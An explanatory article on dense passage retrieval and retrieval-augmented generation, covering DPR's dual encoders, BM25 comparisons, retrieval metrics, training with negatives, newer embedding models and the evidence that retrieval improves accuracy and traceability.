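# Dense passage retrieval in question answering: what it does for accuracy and traceability

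## What does a question-answering system with retrieval consist of?

Dense passage retrieval finds the few short passages in a large collection of documents that bear on a question. A computer turns the question into a list of numbers, called a vector, and looks for the passages whose vectors are nearest to it. The method is best known for its use in question answering, where a language model uses those passages to write the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

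By 2026 such systems are in everyday use. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) lists finance, healthcare, software and law as fields whose generative applications depend on dense retrieval. Companies use the same kind of system to search their own manuals and contracts. Chatbots that search the web before they reply have the same basic design, though their search need not be dense.

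People who build and sell these systems say that a language model gives fewer false answers when its input includes retrieved text, and that a reader can trace each answer to the text it came from.

### From question to answer

*A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens in advance, while retrieval and generation run for every question.

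In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) describe a system that searches a corpus, or collection of documents, to answer questions such as "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?" Their corpus was the English Wikipedia as of 20 December 2018. They removed tables, lists and information boxes, split the remaining text of each article into separate blocks of 100 words, and put the article's title in front of each block. This produced 21,015,324 blocks, called passages, which the system stores and returns instead of whole articles.

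Retrieval systems split documents into passages because usually only a small part of a long document bears on any one question. Processing the rest takes computing time, and language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long input, as Shah and colleagues point out. A long document on many themes is also hard to represent in one vector. But splitting a document every hundred words will often break a sentence in two, and can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Some systems therefore let neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence broken in one passage is whole in the next. Karpukhin and colleagues saw no advantage in overlap, and in their early trials fixed-length blocks did better than natural paragraphs.

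The system then builds an index, a data structure that makes millions of passages quick to search. For keyword search, the index lists the passages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. For dense retrieval, it holds one vector per passage.

The retriever, the part of the system that searches, scores passages against the question about the bad guy and keeps the k best. The designer chooses k, and Karpukhin and colleagues mention values from 20 to 100, out of 21 million passages. Ideally, one of the k is a passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played "the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy.

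The k passages then go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues joined each passage to the question and fed the result in as one text. The answer may be a single word, such as "Sauron", or a full sentence. In many current products, the generator is also instructed to cite one of the passages for each statement, using a number or link.

In its last stage, the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built copied a run of words from one of the passages instead of using a generator, so every answer appeared verbatim in an identifiable text. A generator composes new text. It can combine several passages, or answer from clues when no passage contains the answer word for word, but its sentences need not match anything in the corpus.

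### What the generator knows without a search

A language model can answer many questions without any passages. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and stores a good deal of factual knowledge in them. Lewis and colleagues call this store parametric memory, and they call the searchable index non-parametric memory. In one demonstration, they gave BART, the language model that served as their generator, a text that ended with the words "The Sun" and no passage. BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, which was stored in its weights. Researchers call answering from parametric memory alone "closed-book" and answering with passages "open-book", by analogy with exams.

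Closed-book answers can be fluent and specific but wrong. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season. The researchers explain that spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so the model can only get the date from its training text. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first phase of training. Later training could in principle teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them will guess.

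Parametric memory also goes out of date. The training text ends at some point, and nobody can correct a single fact in the weights as they would correct an encyclopaedia page.

The weights also hold no readable record of which document contributed what, so a closed-book answer comes without provenance, a record of its sources. Asking the model for a source does not fix this, because the model generates the reference from the same weights as the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) mention a New York lawyer who faced sanctions after citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

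A model given retrieved passages can still draw on its parametric memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, and the rest must have come from the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a system that can only copy a span from the passages would have scored zero, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to trace an answer to its source.

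### Two senses of "hallucination"

Some researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement, as Kalai and colleagues do for falsehoods that sound plausible. Others use it to mean a statement that the model's sources do not support, even if it is true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first kind factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. The latter includes content that goes beyond the retrieved text.

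An answer can be correct in either sense without being correct in the other. Suppose the only retrieved passage is the one about Sala Baker, and the generator adds that Peter Jackson directed the films. That is true, but the passage does not support it. The reverse occurred when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, about American abortion law. The answer relied on a real court decision that described the "undue burden" standard and, on its face, supported the answer. But the Supreme Court had overruled that standard in 2022, so the answer was false.

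Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. For example, the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is not a hallucination if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but it is if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. If it cites nothing, they count it as incomplete.

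Vendors have used the term "hallucination" more loosely. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, appeared to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another spoke of "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues found this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

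The choice of definition can greatly change how many answers count as hallucinated. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers from three small language models and had larger models judge them against short reference answers. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to apply the "unsupported" sense, it marked 778 answers as hallucinated. When the prompt asked only for contradictions and false specifics, it marked 430. A human annotator who also looked for falsehood marked 401. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the two counts were much closer, 442 and 397, so the effect depends on how a given judge interprets its instructions.

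These references were only a few words long, so they left much true material unsupported. Whole passages support more, so the gap is probably narrower in a system with retrieval. Valjakka and colleagues also accept that support is often the right thing to measure when a system is supposed to answer from given documents. Still, a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which sense of "hallucination" it measures.

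### Keyword search and the villain problem

Before dense retrieval, the retriever was usually a keyword search that scored passages with BM25, which is still the standard formula. BM25 adds to a passage's score for each word of the question that it contains, and adds more for rare words. If n of the N passages in a corpus contain a word, the word's weight is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). In a corpus of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 2,100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in 2.1 million has a weight of about 2.2. Each repetition of a word in a passage adds less to the score than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

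BM25 is fast, needs no training, and lets anyone see why a passage scored as it did. But it matches words, not their meanings, so as Jiang and colleagues point out, it cannot retrieve a relevant text that shares no words with the question.

The question of who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings* is a milder case. The passage about Sala Baker contains "Lord" and "Rings", so BM25 gives it some points, but every other passage that mentions the trilogy gets the same points, including those about the music, the box office and the New Zealand landscape. The words "bad" and "guy" should single out the right passage, but they add nothing to its score because it uses "villain" instead. A passage about the trilogy that calls the director a nice guy would score higher. Karpukhin and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not as a measured result. They wanted dense retrieval to place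 the vectors for "bad guy" and "villain" close together, so that the right passage would rank higher even though the words differ.

### Measuring the search

Comparing retrievers requires scoring the search alone, before a generator uses the passages. Studies of dense retrieval rely mainly on two measures, which are easy to confuse.

Top-k accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the k retrieved passages contains the answer. In practice, a program checks the passages for the answer string, here "Sauron". Recall at k is the share of the relevant passages in the corpus that appear among the k retrieved, averaged over the questions.

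Suppose a test has two questions and k is 5. The corpus has four relevant passages for the question about the bad guy, and the search returns one of them in its top five. The corpus has one relevant passage for "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?", and the search returns that passage in its top five. If every relevant passage contains the answer string for its question, top-5 accuracy is 2 out of 2, or 100%. Recall at 5 is the average of 1/4 and 1/1, or 62.5%.

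The higher figure is more useful for these two questions because a single good passage is enough to answer either. It would be misleading for a question such as "Which courts have ruled on this clause?", because each missing passage may contain part of the answer and top-k accuracy does not measure that loss.

This measure also relies on string matching, which is crude. A passage that lists Sauron among the characters in a video game counts as a success even though it doesn't show that he is the villain, while one that explains the plot perfectly but calls him only "the Dark Lord" counts as a failure. Recall at k avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which passages are relevant, and nobody can check all 21 million.

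Papers don't use metric names consistently. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) defines recall at k as above, but *GEMS-RAG* (2026), on retrieval from engineering standards, uses "Recall@5" for the share of questions with at least one relevant passage in the top five. On the two-question test, "Recall@5" would be 62.5% by the first paper's formula and 100% by the second's.

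## How does dense passage retrieval find a passage?

Karpukhin and colleagues named their system the Dense Passage Retriever, or DPR. One neural network turns questions into vectors, and another turns passages into vectors. An index then finds the passage vectors with the highest scores for a given question. Retrievers have grown far larger since 2020, but most still follow this design.

### Two encoders and one score

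Both networks start as copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into words and word pieces and puts a special marker in front of them. Each of its twelve layers then updates the numbers that stand for each word piece, using the numbers for all the others. The last layer produces 768 numbers for each word piece and for the marker, and DPR keeps only the marker's. A 100-word passage about Sala Baker and a ten-word question therefore each become a list of 768 numbers.

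Training then makes the two copies different, so that one becomes the passage encoder and the other the question encoder. Neither processes a question and a passage together. Researchers call this a dual encoder.

The score of a passage is the inner product of its vector and the question's vector. The system multiplies the first number of one by the first number of the other, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. In symbols,

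sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p),

where E_Q is the question encoder and E_P the passage encoder.

Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of 768, and the question's vector was (2, 0, 1). A passage with the vector (1, 3, 2) would score 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×2 = 4. Passages with the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) would score 2 and 1, so they would rank second and third. Nobody decides what each number stands for, because the model learns to produce the numbers during training. This makes a DPR score much harder to explain than a BM25 score.

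An inner product grows when two vectors point in more similar directions, but also when either gets longer. Karpukhin and colleagues found that straight-line distance worked about as well as the inner product, while cosine similarity, which ignores length, did worse.

### Why the passages come first

A network that processed the question and the passage together could compare every word of one with every word of the other, so it could capture more than an inner product can, as Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge. But it would have to run once for each passage after the question arrives. Encoding the 21 million passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and a joint network of the same size would need at least that long for every question.

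DPR scores a passage by the inner product of the question vector and the passage vector, which can be computed separately. The passage vector, E_P(p), doesn't depend on the question, so DPR computes it once for each passage and stores it. When a question arrives, DPR runs the question encoder once and compares the result with the stored vectors. Joint networks, which process the question and passage together, are still useful as rerankers to reorder a short list of candidates.

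The drawback is that the 768 numbers in a passage's vector are fixed before anyone asks a question. The passage about Sala Baker may have to match "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?", "Who played Sauron?" or a question about New Zealand actors, and the same vector has to score well against all of them.

Encoding a passage as a vector compresses the information that the search can use. If the vector doesn't capture a detail, that detail can't affect the ranking, even when it is exactly what the user wants to know. This compression doesn't save disk space, because at 32 bits per number, a passage vector takes up 3,072 bytes, about five times as much as 100 words of plain text.

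### Searching 21 million vectors

The passage vectors together take up 21,015,324 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 65 GB, which fits in the memory of a large server. Scoring all of them against one question takes about 16 billion multiplications. Some later systems do score every passage, but DPR avoids this by using a nearest-neighbour index built with the open-source library FAISS.

The index links each passage vector to as many as 512 nearby vectors. A search starts at one vector, scores its neighbours, moves to the better ones, and stops when it finds no further improvement. It scores only a small part of the corpus, so it can miss the best passage. At 4 bytes each, 512 links per passage would add about 43 GB of memory.

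With this index, DPR handled 995 questions per second on one server, returning 100 passages for each. BM25 handled 23.7 per second, but that figure is for a single processor thread, so the two are not directly comparable. BM25's index took about 30 minutes to build, while DPR's took 8.5 hours, on top of the 8.8 hours for the vectors. Adding a passage later requires encoding only that passage, but the whole corpus has to be encoded again if the passage encoder is retrained.

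### Learning from wrong passages

BERT's vectors are of little use for search without further training. Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, searched the 21 million passages for "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings" with BERT before and after DPR's training. Before training, the top five passages came from articles such as "The Sword of Shannara", "Eye of Ra" and "The Enchanted Apples of Oz". After training, they came from the articles on Saruman (twice), Sauron, Morgoth and Legolas, all Tolkien characters.

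For each training question, DPR needs one right passage and some wrong ones. The encoders score them all, and a formula called the loss turns the scores into a single number that measures how badly the encoders did:

L = −ln( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) )

Here s⁺ is the score of the right passage, and the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the wrong ones. The fraction inside the logarithm works as the probability that the encoders assign to the right passage. The loss approaches 0 as this probability approaches 1.

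In the example above, the right passage scores 4 and the two wrong ones score 2 and 1. The probability of the right passage is e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6/64.7 = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the first wrong passage also scores 4, the probability falls to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.72.

Training changes the weights of both encoders in small steps that lower the loss. The larger a wrong passage's share of the probability, the harder each step pushes its score down. That share is 0.11 for the wrong passage that scores 2 and 0.49 for the one that scores 4. A wrong passage that already scores very low therefore barely changes the encoders' weights.

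Adding the same amount to every passage's score for a question leaves the training loss unchanged, so the encoders learn to rank passages but don't learn to recognise when none is relevant. DPR returns k passages for every question, including those the corpus can't answer.

DPR trains on batches of 128 questions and reuses the right passage for each question as a wrong passage for the other 127. Researchers call these reused passages in-batch negatives. The passage that gives the 8th Dalai Lama's birthplace, for example, can serve as a wrong passage for the question about the bad guy. Encoding a separate set of wrong passages for each question would take a lot of computation. With in-batch negatives, the encoders process only 128 questions and 128 passages per batch, and the inner products between them score all 16,384 question-passage pairs.

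Most in-batch negatives are easy, since a passage about a Dalai Lama has little in common with a question about Tolkien. DPR therefore adds one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer string. For the question about the bad guy, it might be a passage about the trilogy's box office. This passage also serves as a negative for the other questions in the batch.

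Karpukhin and colleagues tested each step on held-out questions from Natural Questions. With seven wrong passages per question from outside the batch, top-20 accuracy was 63% to 64%, however they chose the passages. Seven in-batch negatives raised it to 69.1%, and 127 raised it to 73.0%. Adding one BM25 passage per question raised it to 78.0%, and raised top-5 accuracy even more, from 55.8% to 65.8%. The number of wrong passages doesn't explain this last gain, because a batch of only 32 questions with one BM25 passage each reached 77.3% with fewer wrong passages in total. A second BM25 passage per question didn't improve accuracy further.

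The labels "right" and "wrong" are partly guesses. Three of the five question sets that Karpukhin and colleagues used came with answers but no usable passages. For these, they labeled as right the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string, whether or not it supported the answer. Using the same method on Natural Questions lowered top-k accuracy by only about one point.

Wrong labels among the negatives can do more damage. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained a dual encoder on MS MARCO, a set of questions from the search engine Bing, and looked for hard negatives among the passages the encoder scored highest. They checked these passages by hand for 100 questions and found that about 70% of those without a "relevant" label were in fact relevant. Using such passages as negatives lowered the retriever's score, which rewards placing a relevant passage near the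 top, from 33.3 to 26.0. Filtering out the doubtful ones with a joint network raised it to 36.4.

On Natural Questions, RocketQA reached a top-20 accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 78.4% for DPR. Qu and colleagues also used a different base model, larger batches and extra training questions, so the filtering accounts for only part of the gain.

### How well DPR worked in 2020

The table gives top-20 accuracy on five question sets, with DPR trained separately on each. BM25 appears twice because Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) reran it in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* and got higher figures.

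| Question set | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 62.9% | 78.4% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 76.4% | 79.4% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 80.7% | 79.8% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 71.1% | 63.2% |

On Natural Questions, DPR was far ahead of BM25 in both the original results and the replication by Ma and colleagues. On TriviaQA, its lead shrank from 12.5 points in the original to 3 in the replication. Ma and colleagues couldn't explain why the original BM25 figures were so low, because the code for them was not public. They confirmed DPR's results to within half a point, using encoders trained on several question sets at once. This joint training helped most on CuratedTREC, which has only about 1,100 training questions of its own, and raised DPR to 89.1% there, well above BM25.

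SQuAD is the exception, and Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture two reasons. Its annotators wrote their questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, so the questions tend to repeat the paragraph's words, which favours BM25. The paragraphs also came from only 500 or so articles, which made the training examples very one-sided. The first reason suggests caution with any test that has questions written from the text, since people who search a corpus usually haven't seen the passage they need.

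The two methods also find different passages. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 ranked first a passage about British Cycling that repeats the names of both countries, while DPR found the article on the Irish Sea. BM25 did better on a question about the character Thoros of Myr, where the rare name was the key to finding the right passage. On Natural Questions, Ma and colleagues found that the top twenty passages from each method typically had only about two in common.

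Better retrieval led to better answers. The system answered 41.5% of Natural Questions with exactly the expected words when it used DPR's passages, and 32.6% when it used BM25's. On SQuAD, it answered 29.8% with DPR's passages and 38.1% with BM25's.

DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer string for 78.4% of questions, but only 41.5% of questions were answered correctly. Part of this gap comes from the component that picked out the answer, and part from the strict requirement of an exact match. String matching also makes the 78.4% overstate the share of questions for which DPR found evidence. In Reichman and Heck's search for the bad guy, DPR's first passage came from the article on Saruman, a lesser villain, and still counted as containing the answer.

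### What training changes inside the encoder

DPR beat BM25 on Natural Questions after training on only 1,000 example questions, which suggests that much of what it needed was already in BERT. Reichman and Heck looked for evidence of this inside the network.

The first test used a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick the relevant passage from the frozen network's numbers for a question and a few passages. The wrong passages were close misses, often differing from the right one in only a fact or two. With two passages to choose from, the probe was right 84% of the time using plain BERT and 82% using BERT after DPR's training. With five passages, it was right 61% and 56% of the time. So DPR's training had not made BERT any better at separating relevant passages from close misses.

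This is consistent with the large improvement in search, because a probe can learn its own way of combining the numbers in a vector, whereas search uses only the inner product. Reichman and Heck conclude that DPR's training moves matching questions and passages closer together in the vector space, using distinctions that BERT could already make.

They then counted the neurons (small computing units) that contributed strongly to the network's output. For the question about the bad guy, the count rose from 100 before DPR's training to 533 after it. They interpret this to mean that the training opens more routes to the same stored knowledge, so that differently worded texts can reach it.

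In their third experiment, Reichman and Heck chose 284 questions that both versions of BERT had matched with the right passage, and had GPT-4 write a false version of the fact behind each one. They used three editing methods to overwrite the true facts in BERT with the false ones, then looked for the true facts after DPR's training. Depending on the method, 81%, 87% or 100% of the successfully removed facts were still missing. From this they make a bolder claim, that the knowledge in the pretrained model limits what the retriever can find.

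The experiment doesn't establish this limit, which would be serious for a company that wants to search documents about products newer than its encoder. Reichman and Heck counted a fact as removed when a probe could no longer pick out its passage, but a search of the corpus might still find that passage. They had also replaced each fact with a falsehood, and a model altered this way may behave differently from one that was never trained on the subject. With two of the methods, between 13% and 19% of the removed facts came back. The passage encoder also takes the passage's text as input, so its weights don't have to supply every fact. More plausibly, an encoder represents unfamiliar names and subjects less well, which would make their passages harder to find but not impossible.

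The first two findings hold for DPR but not for all retrievers. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (*Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, 2025) repeated both experiments, though not the editing, and saw a similar pattern in DPR's question encoder. The passage encoder often did worse on the probe than plain BERT, perhaps because it must compress a longer text into its vector. In a retriever built on Llama, a much larger language model, training for search improved the probe's accuracy in the deeper layers by 18% to 22% and activated fewer neurons instead of more. Yao and colleagues also warn that counting neurons may be an unreliable way to study dense retrieval. Reichman and Heck's account is therefore best read as a description of BERT-based DPR, and most of the strongest retrievers today use larger language models.

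### The retrievers of 2025 and 2026

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a good example of the newer kind, turned three of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models into encoders. The largest has 8 billion weights, compared with about 110 million in DPR's version of BERT. These models process text from left to right, so the encoder takes its vector from a marker at the end, after the model has processed the whole text. The vectors have 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model.

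Other developers have taken the same approach. *Giga-Embeddings* (Minkin, 2026) describes an encoder with 10 billion weights, about 1.8 billion of which are active for any one word piece. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presented Nvidia's newest family in December 2026. The family has models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and had the best results on the retrieval benchmark RTEB as of 30 November. The family's latest version can also encode images of documents. The developers kept its text vectors unchanged, so users don't have to encode their text collections again.

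Training data has grown too. DPR was trained on about 59,000 questions from Natural Questions, while Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write about 150 million training pairs. They still use in-batch and hard negatives, but they ignore any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the correct passage, because it may well be relevant.

Zhang and colleagues also score with cosine similarity, which had worked less well for DPR. Cosine scores run only from −1 to 1. If these scores went straight into the loss, even a perfect match in a batch of 128 could get no more than 5.5% of the probability. To spread the scores out, Zhang and colleagues first divide them by a small constant called the temperature.

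Many encoders now accept an instruction along with the question, such as to find passages that answer it or questions that mean the same. Qwen3 Embedding puts the instruction only in front of the question, so one set of stored passage vectors can serve several tasks. But because the instruction changes only the question's vector, it can't recover a detail that a passage's vector lacks.

*The Fusion Tax* (2026) reports that two older encoders scored 0.06 lower without their instructions on a set of duplicate questions from Quora. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant texts rank near the top of the first ten results. Across seven collections, a newer Qwen3 encoder was the best on four and weaker than the older ones on the other three, so a newer encoder isn't the better choice for every corpus.

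Larger vectors need more storage. If each vector had 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, the vectors for DPR's 21 million passages would take up about 344 GB instead of 65 GB. To save space, some developers train the encoder so that the first part of each vector also works by itself and users can cut off the rest. Others use quantization, which stores each number less precisely, in 8 bits or even 1 bit.

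Compressing the vectors can make retrieval less accurate, depending on how much they are compressed. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, tested an encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. Its retrieval score stayed the same at 8 bits per number. The encoder kept 92% of that score with only the first 256 numbers, 67% with the first 64, and 49% with all 1,024 numbers stored at 1 bit each. The 49% figure may be too low, because the test software treated the packed bits as ordinary numbers, whereas a real 1-bit index counts how many bits differ.

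Ponel and colleagues tested only small collections and expect larger losses in big ones, where more wrong passages lie close to the right one. Still, *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MS MARCO, a much larger collection. Cutting vectors from 1,024 numbers to 512 halved the storage and lowered retrieval performance by only 1.4%. Storing each number in 8 bits had almost no effect on performance, but using 1 bit lowered it considerably.

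*Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* describes the dual encoder as the predominant design for large-scale dense retrieval. Many newer systems use one shared network for questions and passages instead of two, but still encode each question and passage separately. Each passage still gets one vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector and the question's vector. Cosine similarity is the same calculation on vectors scaled to length 1. The Qwen3 encoders accept texts of up to about 32,000 word pieces, and the largest model turns any text, from a single sentence to one of that length, into 4,096 numbers.

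## Why is retrieval expected to reduce hallucination and make answers traceable?

Lewis and colleagues expected an external memory to ease some of the problems of parametric memory, because people can inspect and change its text. To test this, they joined DPR to BART, which has about 400 million weights, and trained the two together.

### How the passages enter the answer

DPR retrieves k passages, and the system turns their scores into probabilities in the same way as DPR's training loss does:

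p(z | x) = e^(s(z)) / Σ e^(s(z′))

Here x is the question, z is a passage, s(z) is the inner product of their vectors, and the sum runs over the k retrieved passages.

BART then processes the question with one passage at a time. It writes the answer y word by word, giving each word y_i a probability that depends on the question, the passage and the words already written. Each of the k passages produces a different set of word probabilities, and Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining them.

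RAG-Sequence treats a single passage as the source of the whole answer:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

For each of the k retrieved passages, the model multiplies the probabilities of the words in the answer to get the probability of the whole answer given that passage. It weights each result by the retriever's probability for the passage, then adds them up. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out the other 21 million passages.

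RAG-Token allows a different passage for each word:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

RAG-Token mixes the passages' predictions for each word, then multiplies the results. Suppose an answer has two words and the retriever gives each of two passages a probability of 0.5. With one passage, BART gives the first word a probability of 0.9 and the second word 0.1. With the other passage, these probabilities are reversed. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token is therefore better at combining passages that each contain only half the answer. On Natural Questions, the two models scored almost the same, 44.5% for RAG-Sequence and 44.1% for RAG-Token.

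The training examples are pairs of questions and answers, with no label for the right passage. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, which gives more weight to passages that make BART more likely to write that answer. Only the question encoder and BART change during training, so the index doesn't need to be rebuilt because the passage encoder that produced it stays fixed.

### A probability for each passage

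The formulas have a separate term for each passage, so we can also calculate how much each one contributed to the answer. Suppose DPR gives a passage about Sala Baker a probability of 0.6 and a passage about the trilogy's music 0.4. BART gives the answer "Sauron" a probability of 0.8 with the Baker passage and 0.1 with the music passage. The total probability of "Sauron" is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The Baker passage accounts for 0.48 of that, or 92%. By Bayes' rule, this is the model's probability that the Baker passage was responsible for the answer. RAG-Token allows this calculation for every word.

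This is a form of provenance, but it has limits. A high figure means that BART gave the answer a high probability with that passage in its input, which doesn't establish that the passage supports the answer. The figures also add up to 100% over the retrieved passages, which leaves no share for what BART learned in training. If the passages had no effect on BART's output, each would keep the probability that the retriever gave it. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty passage for questions where the search found nothing useful, but none of their three ways of giving it a probability improved results, so they left it out.

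Most current systems don't produce such figures. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, includes a summary of a September 2025 seminar talk in which Qingyao Ai of Tsinghua University said that existing RAG methods all place the retrieved documents in the language model's input. In such a system, the generator processes all k passages in one long prompt and computes one probability for each next word. It doesn't sum over passages, so it gives no separate share for each one. Products usually offer citations instead, which the generator writes as part of its answer and which may or may not show where the answer came from.

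### The argument for accuracy

The expectation that retrieval will reduce false answers rests on three premises:

1. The corpus contains the answer, and the text there is correct.
2. The search returns a passage with the answer among its k results. This depends on the retriever.
3. The generator takes the answer from that passage instead of from its weights. This depends mainly on the generator, but the retriever can make it harder by returning misleading passages too.

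Any of these can fail. Lewis and colleagues concede that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. They also mention a question that an encyclopaedia can't answer, about the weather in Volcano, California. Kalai and colleagues describe errors that have little to do with missing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, a miscount that searching a corpus may not prevent.

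The three premises don't have to hold every time for retrieval to be worthwhile. Suppose the corpus contains the correct answer to 95% of questions, the retriever finds it for 80% of those, and the generator uses it properly in 90% of the cases where it is found. The system then answers about 68% of questions correctly from its passages. That is a large gain over a generator that answers a third of them correctly without retrieval, but for almost a third of questions the system still relies on the generator's memory or makes an error. To eliminate false answers, all three premises would have to hold for every question, or the system would have to decline to answer whenever one of them failed.

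Lewis and colleagues found that retrieval clearly improved accuracy. RAG-Sequence, with about 626 million trainable weights, correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions. The best comparable closed-book model without special pretraining, T5 with 11 billion weights, answered 34.5%, and a T5 model closer in size to RAG-Sequence answered 28.9%.

Lewis and colleagues also showed that accuracy depends on the retriever. On held-out questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0% with its trained retriever, 41.2% with DPR left as it was, and 31.8% with BM25. On FEVER, where the system checks claims against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever, 75.1% against 74.5%. They think this is because the claims centre on named people and things, which suits BM25's word matching.

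These scores measure correct answers, so they measure hallucination only indirectly. For a more direct test, Lewis and colleagues had BART and RAG-Token write clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants name a person or thing from a fact about it. Given "Washington", BART falsely wrote that this state has the most counties in the US. RAG-Token wrote that it is the only state named after a US president.

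Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of such clues without knowing which system wrote each one, and they could search the internet. They judged factuality, meaning whether trusted external sources could corroborate the clue.

| Judgement on factuality | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| RAG better | 42.7% |
| BART better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority | 20.8% |

When the evaluators preferred one clue, they chose RAG's six times as often as BART's. But this comparison doesn't give a hallucination rate for either system, and retrieval left many errors in place, since both clues were poor in 17.7% of pairs. The task was also writing clues rather than answering questions. BART is tiny by 2026 standards, and a generator that makes fewer mistakes on its own has less to gain from retrieval.

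### Changing the index to change the answer

The best evidence that the generator uses the passages comes from an experiment with two indexes. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" They ran the same trained model with an index of Wikipedia from each date.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
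|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index changed most of the answers without further training. This supports the premise that the generator takes its answers from the passages, because answers that came from the model's weights would have stayed the same. It also shows how an organisation can keep a system up to date by editing documents.

About 30% of the answers were still wrong when the index matched the year. The 12% in the table may come from BART's memory or from newer articles that still mention the previous leader. The questions were unusually favourable because they all followed one template and asked for a fact that Wikipedia states plainly.

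On Natural Questions, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. These cases probably contribute little to its overall accuracy of 44.5%. DPR's top 20 passages lacked the answer string for 21.6% of all the questions in the set. If the passages in this experiment lacked it no more often, these cases account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of that accuracy. For hallucination, the errors are more worrying, because almost nine in ten answers in these cases were wrong.

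### The argument for traceability

The claim that readers can trace an answer to its source has premises of its own:

1. The external memory is text that people can read and edit.
2. The system knows which passages the generator used.
3. Those passages contain the evidence for the answer. This depends on the retriever.
4. A reader can compare the answer with the passages and see whether they support it.

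Lewis and colleagues gave their system a memory of raw text, which they describe as both "human-readable" and "human-writable". Some earlier systems stored facts as learned vectors instead. Their system uses passage vectors only to find the text, and the generator, BART, receives the words themselves. Some newer generators take in vectors in place of the text.

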